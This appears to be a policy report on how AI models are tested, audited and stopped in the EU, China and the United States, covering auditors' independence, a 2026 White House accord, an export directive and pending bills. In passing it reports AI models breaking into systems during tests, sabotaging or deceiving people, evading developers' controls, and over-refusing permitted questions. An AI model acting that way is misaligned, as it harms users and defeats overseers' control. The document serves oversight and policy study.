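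Some campaigners worry that the EU will do no more than ask questions. Uuk reports that in November The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things such as compute and test results. They also asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

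Europe's first four months of enforcement support the campaigners' point. The office has the legal power that the American states lack, but so far it has used that power to ask companies for better descriptions of their own work. Evaluating even one model would show whether the access provisions work, how long the process takes and how closely a company's results match those of an independent team.

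### China's two tests for public chatbots

China's procedure comes closest to requiring companies to pass a test. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

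Companies in China also test first, but the government sets how many questions they must ask and what score they need. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, builds on a February 2024 technical document that introduced the question banks and pass marks.

| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
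| Whether it refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | At least 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company must also check a sample of its training data by hand. In at least 4,000 items, 96% or more must be acceptable.

The third test in the table has questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Without it, a developer could pass the second test by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounded political. The rule against excessive caution in NIST's spoiler exercise serves the same purpose.

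The company then submits its self-assessment to the CAC's office in its province, along with its question bank and its list of blocked keywords. Officials test the service with their own questions before the central office makes its decision. If they are dissatisfied, the company has to make changes and try again. The officials' test gives the company a good reason not to exaggerate its scores, since officials may find the faults and keep the product off the market.

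The system can also handle many products, and 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024. Officials can manage this many because they ask every chatbot similar questions and need only black-box access. In Stein and colleagues' terms, this testing is closer to a standard benchmark than to a deep red-teaming exercise.

But the pass marks would be far too low for the most dangerous subjects. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions, and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a passing score would not be reassuring if even one of those answers contained a workable recipe for a biological weapon. A fixed set of questions is also a poor test of whether a chatbot can resist an attacker who spends seven hours looking for a jailbreak.

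The tests reflect different priorities from the American and European laws. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The most politically important group covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state or divide the country, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to self-replication, deception, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no number of questions or pass mark for them.

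The procedure also applies to the public service, not to the model itself. It does not cover a company's internal use of a model, and it seems not to cover the publication of model weights, which users can run without the registered chatbot's filters. CAISI's tests of downloaded DeepSeek weights showed how easily a common jailbreak can bypass such a model's safeguards.

Outsiders can't judge how well the government's test works. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have registered, so users can see that a chatbot passed, but it doesn't publish its questions, the scores or the number of applicants that failed.

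The plans for broader AI legislation that China discussed in 2026 do not by themselves change these requirements, because registration rests on the 2023 measures and the standard. A new law could add cyberattack or loss of control to the subjects that companies must test. The CAC would then need examiners with different expertise, since an official who can recognise a forbidden political opinion in a chatbot's reply may not be able to tell whether a piece of code would break into a bank's network.

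## Independent evaluators hired by companies

In China, public officials run the second test of a chatbot. In the United States, a developer that wants an outside check usually invites a private evaluator, whose funding may come from charitable grants, developers' fees or both. The evaluator can run its own tests on the model, by attacking it or measuring what it can do, or it can audit the company, by checking whether staff followed the company's rules and the law. People often call both "auditing", but a company can do well in one and badly in the other.

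### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose a developer promises that three biologists will attack each new model for two weeks before release. A tester would put new questions to the model to see whether it helps with a biological weapon. An auditor would ask for the biologists' contracts and test logs, check that they attacked the version the developer released, and find out who read their report. The tester might get a dangerous answer even though the developer kept its promise, and the auditor might learn that the biologists left after a week even though the model was harmless.

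A tester mainly needs the model, preferably with the option of switching off its safeguards, and enough weeks to learn how it behaves. Testers must know a subject such as virology or hacking and be skilled at getting answers out of a model. An auditor needs the company's records, its unredacted reports and interviews with its staff, and a thorough audit takes months. Auditors must be good at tracing documents and asking awkward questions, and know enough about the technology to recognise a weak test.

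*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with more than 40 co-authors in January 2026, proposes audits that combine the two jobs. Some of the co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if companies took the advice. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level of assurance | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
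|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, extensive documents, interviews in several departments | That the parts examined are typical and nobody is hiding anything | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | White-box access and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works | Several million dollars a year |
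| Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections and checks on the computer chips | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends limited audits for frontier AI in general and, as a near-term goal, moderate audits for the leading companies. It describes high assurance as very difficult at present and very high assurance as infeasible.

Moderate audits would fill a gap in US state laws, because the auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests. They would also check that the model they examined was the one customers were using.

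These costs are rough guesses, but the largest companies could probably afford them easily. For a start-up with $30 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would take about 3% of that revenue. Khan says audits and pre-release evaluations could be a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays.

An accurate audit of one product can also be misleading about the company as a whole. The flagship chatbot may be well protected while an internal research model with wider permissions is not, or the company may relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, but nobody has agreed on how large a change should count.

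Khan also points out that an audit that only checks whether a developer followed its own framework does not establish whether the developer's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Anthropic proposes a review that would cover both. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish its opinion of the report's reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk.

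### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its four parts are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

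The auditor's job is unclear. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the auditor will assess whether a company's internal controls work. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that the auditor will assess whether the AI systems themselves work as their designers intended. An auditor could do much of the work of assessing controls by examining procedures and records, but assessing the systems requires testing the models. One company could probably hire an accounting firm and another a team of hackers, and both could claim to have complied with the accord.

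On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a roadmap for technical controls by that date, including some to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

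The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies' pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore sign a contract on 31 December for an audit that ends in 2029.

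The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could help write the standards in January, which might improve them, but it would later be judging its own work. The reports go to a committee of the company's board, and Rugaber and colleagues mention no duty to show them to the government or the public.

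Critics objected to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the reporters he was sceptical of trusting self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, but setting dates makes their promises easier to check. From 1 January, anybody can ask the six companies to name their auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the December meeting "adds heft" to the nonbinding agreement. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress does, it will have to decide who chooses the auditors, a choice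 the accord leaves to the companies.

### When the company chooses and pays

An evaluator that reports a serious danger may prevent a profitable launch, and the client can hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. A fee that does not depend on the result helps only a little, because the evaluator still wants the next contract. An evaluator might respond to this pressure without being dishonest, for example by describing a worrying result as "inconclusive" and recommending further study.

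The small number of clients makes this worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If a firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide about 17%. The firm could bring each share below the limit by taking on clients outside frontier AI, but then fewer of its staff would work on the most dangerous models.

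Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Even if charitable grants covered all of METR's funding, it could not test models before release unless developers gave it access. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, while allowing other team members to take part if they disclose theirs.

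Anthropic's proposal and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggest several remedies, but neither offers much evidence on how well these remedies would work for AI. The weaknesses described here are therefore based mostly on reasoning.

Licensing would let a public body decide who may evaluate models and revoke licences for bad work. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. But qualifications and paperwork are easier to examine than talent, so a large consulting firm might get a licence while three highly skilled jailbreakers did not. The proposal would, however, let unlicensed specialists do limited jobs under a licensed lead auditor. The regulator would also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two licensed bodies could test models for biological weapons risks.

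Anthropic also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. But an evaluator can explain its reasoning well and still miss a dangerous flaw. The agency cannot easily tell when this has happened, because an evaluator that missed a flaw looks much like one that correctly found nothing wrong with a safe model. The paper suggests having another auditor repeat some audits with the same access. That would be a fairer basis for ratings, but it would use up scarce staff.

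Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Of all the remedies, random assignment deals most directly with the company's power to choose, but it only works if there are enough good evaluators. With three in the pool, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same one as last time, and if all three are lenient, random assignment makes no difference. A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can also be slow to hand over documents.

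Under pooled funding, all the developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose its income for upsetting one company. But the developers share an interest in inexpensive, lenient evaluations, so they should not control the fund together. *Frontier AI Auditing* also considers payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. That might work well for ordinary accidents. In a catastrophe, though, an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay evaluators to look for risks of greater damage. Some insurers are already trying to exclude all AI-related harm from their policies.

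Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and a body that evaluates it. Without one, a tester who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to judge it leniently. However, a long wait would keep out many of the people who understand these models best, and a short one would have little effect. As a compromise, the paper suggests that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor. The lead auditor would have to be able to check their work for this arrangement to provide real independence.

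Freedom to publish would be the quickest remedy to adopt, since a developer can write it into a contract without waiting for a new law. Anthropic proposes that evaluators protect confidential material but otherwise be generally free to publish, including complaints about how the company treated them. An evaluator may still keep quiet to protect its access to the next model, and a company can interpret "confidential" very broadly. A small evaluator might also fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a bad report. The paper therefore recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but warns against protection so wide that nobody is liable for a harm the audit should have caught.

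The accord does not seem to include any of these remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further. Instead, the six companies agreed to hire their own auditors by then.

### What evaluators have been given and refused

Some companies have given outside evaluators considerable access. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the review among the first limited audits of frontier AI.

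When METR assessed OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also considered models that did not exist yet. Its analysis used what OpenAI had told it privately about what the company expected its future models to be able to do. This information was valuable, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for it.

OpenAI also invited outside reviewers to criticize earlier drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. The assessment dealt with attempts to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, which is important because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

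These are among the best cases. According to the paper, even the deepest arrangements with METR and Apollo Research in 2025 consisted of:

- testing through an API, including versions without refusal training;
- some internal documents and private assurances from the company;
- some of the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering;
- one interview with a member of staff.

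Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internal workings. When companies shared the chain of thought, they sometimes provided a few fixed examples of their choosing rather than the reasoning behind each answer the evaluator received. A tester who gets a suspicious answer needs to see the reasoning behind that particular answer.

Companies also often refused to guarantee that they would not train on an evaluator's questions. Without that guarantee, an evaluator may have to write a new test for the next model. Some developers limited the number of questions so severely that testing became very slow, updated the model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

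If a client withholds evidence without a good reason, a financial auditor can say so in the report and decline to give a clean opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same practice for AI. This would be more persuasive than politely noting "limited access", but an evaluator that needs access to the company's next model would risk losing it.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to investigate Claude's four break-ins. This access is closer to a moderate audit than a single interview was, but it covers only those incidents.

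Developers also have a legitimate reason for caution, because one of the private evaluators, Irregular, supplied the test environment in which those break-ins happened. Anthropic's proposal would require anyone with special access to a model, such as a version without safeguards, to protect it with security that matches the danger.

The standard terms for such work are improving. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluators founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits payment that depends on the result. It also asks that evaluators be free to choose their own methods and that any limits on access or publication be disclosed. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, so outsiders can at least compare those with the standard.

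Other developers reveal less. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing but does not name the testers. Meta and xAI have used outside evaluators less consistently. The accord may therefore change more at those two companies than at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already had regular evaluators when they signed it.

### How many evaluators there are

There is no official register of qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* names four specialised private bodies as examples: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. The forum's founders include six more: Transluce, the research institute RAND, AVERI, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test safeguards, bring the total named here to 13.

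Most independent evaluators test for only some risks. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research mainly tests for deception. A reasonable guess is that about a dozen private bodies can test some aspect of a leading model, but only two to five could lead even a limited audit of a company. None of them is certified. Khan found in June 2026 that the system of certified assessors in OpenAI's blueprint did not yet exist, and Anthropic wrote the same month that there was no mature ecosystem of independent evaluators.

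The evaluators also have few staff. The paper put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and estimated that all the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff. Those figures date from January 2026 and may have risen since.

If a moderate audit takes ten people four months, auditing the six signatories once a year would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time, which the existing evaluators could probably manage. But if all six audits began in January 2027, they would need 60 people at once. METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 staff, including researchers and office staff. Illinois will add compulsory yearly audits from 2028.

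The companies may therefore turn to large accounting, consulting or cybersecurity firms, which have plenty of staff and long experience of handling clients' secrets. The paper suggests that such firms work with small specialist evaluators, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. It also proposes training academics, including graduate students who have the technical skills and could use the money. Both proposals would increase the supply of evaluators faster than waiting for METR to grow, but an accounting firm that signs an audit must be able to judge the quality of its specialists' tests.

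Anthropic thinks a government agency could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Until then, a sudden rise in demand for audits could make them worse, according to the paper. An evaluator with more clients than it can handle may send two junior testers for two weeks when the job needs ten experienced ones for four months.

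## Who can stop a release in the United States

A private evaluator that finds a serious danger can warn the developer, and sometimes the public, but it can't keep the model off the market. American officials usually can't either. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to send a letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models that customers were already using.

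### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had received an "export control directive" covering its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. It presumably could not quickly tell which users were American.

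Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models. If the Journal is right, one of the most forceful American actions yet against an AI model began with a tip from another company, and CAISI's testers may have had little to do with it.

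Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it created no risk that other models on the market did not. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding. The objection has some force because UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system in its 2025 review. If any jailbreak justified a recall, every leading model could be recalled. To single out Fable 5, officials would have needed to show that, once jailbroken, it could do something dangerous that its rivals could not.

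Such a directive is usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of sensitive technology. Under that law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which explains why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff. The department can impose a control on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The law exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court.

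These features make export control fast, but it is poorly suited to the danger. The directive, read literally, did not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak. It also cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

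Other critics suspected a political motive. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in its *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for years of frightening talk about AI. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outsiders.

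Just Security published its essay while the dispute was still open, and the terms on which the dispute ended are unclear. That limits the case's value as a precedent, because another developer can't tell from it what would persuade officials to restore a model.

### Do releases now need approval?

On paper, the US government cannot stop a release. President Trump's order of 2 June gave it no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

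Later accounts describe the practice differently. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer in December, describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

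A voluntary scheme could work as a licence. For example, a developer might give the government a new model 30 days before release, and on day 28 officials might ask for two more weeks. The order lets the company refuse, but it might wait because its lawyers remember the letter to Anthropic. Officials wouldn't have to threaten anything, and the company might honestly describe the delay as its own choice.

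It's hard to know how often this happens, because the administration has not published the framework. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary in practice too would be a developer that launched a model after officials had asked it to wait and faced no consequences.

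For now, "de facto licensing" is a plausible description of the pressure on companies, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows the criteria and the deadline, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Secrecy adds to the problem. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit by early September, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption.

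### What can follow a bad result

Suppose testers find, ten days before a launch, that a new model gives expert help with making a virus more contagious. The developer replies that its filters will catch such requests, and the testers doubt it. The law could provide for any of these responses:

- Advice. The testers recommend a delay or a better filter, and the developer decides. CAISSI's agreements work like this.
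- Disclosure. The developer or the government publishes the finding, perhaps without the technical details. Customers and investors can then react, but probably not within ten days.
- A fine. The developer pays if it breaks a rule. The model may already be in use by the time anyone collects the money.
- A court order. An agency asks a judge to stop the launch and has to present evidence. The developer can answer it.
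- An emergency halt. An official stops the launch at once, and the developer contests the decision afterwards.
- Refusal of a licence. The developer may not launch until an agency says yes, so the model stays unreleased even if the agency says nothing.

Advice or a fine lets the public use the model while the two sides are still arguing, whereas a licence requirement delays the release until they have finished. A court order or an emergency halt requires an official to act, so a model that nobody has examined is released by default.

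Whether a fine stops a release also depends on its size. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, proposed in the Senate in September 2025, would forbid the deployment of advanced systems outside a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the software firm ObjectSecurity. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a year of minimum penalties would be $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but a company might still pay it to keep a very profitable product on sale.

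### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint, published the same day as the June order, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

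In the virus example, the company could therefore launch on time, but it would have to disclose publicly that government testers had advised against it. That requirement would strongly deter a company with cautious business customers, but it would be a weaker deterrent if a rival had just released a similar model and the company feared losing its market.

Under the blueprint, if CAISI misses a deadline set by law because it lacks staff, hardware or other resources, the developer may release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that wanted government customers would still have a reason to get its model tested.

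The mandatory test has no start date. It would begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI recommends adding new duties gradually. This caution is sensible for an agency with $10 million a year, but if Congress passed the blueprint and underfunded CAISI, there might be no mandatory test for years. Khan argues in a review for the Institute for Security and Technology that the blueprint's most important obligations depend on evaluation methods that have yet to be developed.

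### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic would rely on private evaluators where OpenAI would rely on CAISI. Large developers would have to start using at least one independent evaluator regularly within six months of a law being enacted. Each developer would publish a risk report every six months for the evaluator to review, so a model could come out between reviews.

The framework does not settle who may block a model. It offers legislators a range of options, including one in which a government agency looks for four kinds of violation:

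1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The third item is useful because a company could face a penalty for giving its evaluator only five days and a slow connection, whatever the evaluator found. None of the three state laws has such a rule.

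The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. These remedies mostly come after a launch. In the virus example, the agency might find it easier to stop the developer's next model than the one that worried the testers.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. An evaluator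 that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

Anthropic says the bill represents the June framework, but the word "imminent" could make a large difference. If a model helps someone design a virus, the attack might come a year later, after months of laboratory work. A court could reasonably find that the risk was serious and foreseeable but not imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That depends on whether the draft would displace older powers such as export control, which the June directive shows can be broad.

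### Three bills in Congress

Three bills under consideration in early December 2026 would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released its draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

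The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before public release. Evaluators on site could follow a model through training, which would avoid much of the trouble outside testers have with late or limited access. But evaluators who work with a company's engineers every day may come to see problems as the engineers do. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, though each would need time to learn the next company's systems.

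The draft would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous, including the model in the virus example. It would also let CAISSI limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or the resources used to develop them, and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, Hashim and colleagues write, CAISSI could ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let officials intervene before there was a finished model to test.

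The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other duties would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, the standards and routine tests would begin around September 2028. Until then, the secretary could issue an emergency order but might have few test results to base it on. When the sponsors announced their earlier outline, Jacobs described the power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

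Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private evaluators called independent verification organisations would do the testing. The regulator could stop the virus-capable model by withholding approval, without having to prove an emergency. But it would rely on a private evaluator's work, so it would need enough skilled staff to notice a careless evaluation.

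The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, but he has not formally joined her revised version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials who wanted to block a model would therefore have to argue that it was dangerous without citing a standard it had failed.

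Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Three sets of rules would each have a 180-day deadline, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the reporting rules but concluded that the government could "still only act on large events".

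| Proposal | Who tests | Does a release need approval? | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISSI | No, only a test | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | No | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No general licence, but the model must meet federal standards | The commerce secretary |
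| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No | The new regulator |

Another proposal, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would put testing in the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons and so has experience with secret, dangerous knowledge. The programme would have to start within 90 days and offer both standardised and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

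In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take emergency action. Requiring developers to keep this ability would support any of the other bills, because an order to halt a model achieves little if the company can't carry it out.

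In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). So a government veto had support in both chambers only three months after an order ruled out licensing.

### What happens when the testers fall behind

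A rule about missed deadlines could decide whether a testing law works. Suppose a government body has two teams that each take one month to test one model, so it can complete 24 tests a year. Five developers each make eight releases that the law covers, for a total of 40.

If a missed deadline permits release, as in OpenAI's blueprint, 16 of the 40 models are released untested every year. If it forbids release instead, those 16 models join a backlog that grows by eight months' work each year, because two teams need eight months to test 16 models. A developer that submitted a model at the start of the second year would wait until September for its test to begin. A year later, the wait would be 16 months.

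The backlog would probably not keep growing at that rate, because developers would adapt. They might reduce the number of tests by combining several small updates into one release, or by dropping a model that had become obsolete while it waited. But this would also delay any safety fixes in those updates, so such a law would need a separate fast route for fixes.

Under the permissive rule, it matters most which 16 models go untested. If the teams test models in order of arrival, that depends on chance or on what developers do. A company with a worrying model could submit it in a busy month, then take two weeks to provide a working connection. The law could prevent this by starting the testing period only when testers have full access. It could also let testers take the most dangerous-looking models first, so that the ones they missed were mostly minor updates.

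Four teams could complete 48 tests a year, enough to cover all 40 releases if the releases came at a steady pace. At $250,000 per person, four teams of ten would use up CAISI's entire budget. If each team had a dozen testers for each of the four risks in Anthropic's proposal, or 48 people, the four teams would cost $48 million.

Lighter tests for small updates would help almost as much as new staff. If half of the 40 releases needed only a one-week check, the year's work would fall to about 25 team-months. Two teams can supply 24, so they could examine nearly every model. But testers would occasionally give a quick check to an update that needed a full test, especially when a little extra training had produced a large new ability.

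Companies release models at an uneven pace, and a launch by one leading company gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Even four teams would fall behind if six models arrived in the same month, so a testing body needs some spare capacity, which legislators may see as waste in a quiet month.

### Should the government have a veto?

The best argument for a veto is that some harms can't be undone. A company can't take back published model weights or instructions for making a virus. Officials who wrongly delay a safe model for two months deprive people of its benefits for that time, but letting a dangerous one through could kill people. A fine or lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm, and a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not compensate the victims.

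Supporters also doubt that companies will follow advice when it is expensive. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory independent evaluations and binding government safety standards. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests safeguards and might gain work from such a law, but most of the others named in the letter are consumer and public-interest groups with no obvious business to gain.

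A separate ARI proposal addresses the shortage of private evaluators. The government would do the testing at first and, if a healthy market developed, gradually hand it over to private bodies it had approved. The government would always keep the authority to act when the private system failed. This is more realistic than assuming that enough good evaluators will appear by a date in a statute, but it depends on Congress giving the government testers much more money.

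The June directive is another argument for a veto. The government stopped two models without any AI licensing law, so officials might still block releases even if a new statute gave them no veto. A law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal might protect developers better than the present arrangement, provided it also stopped officials from using export controls to get round those limits.

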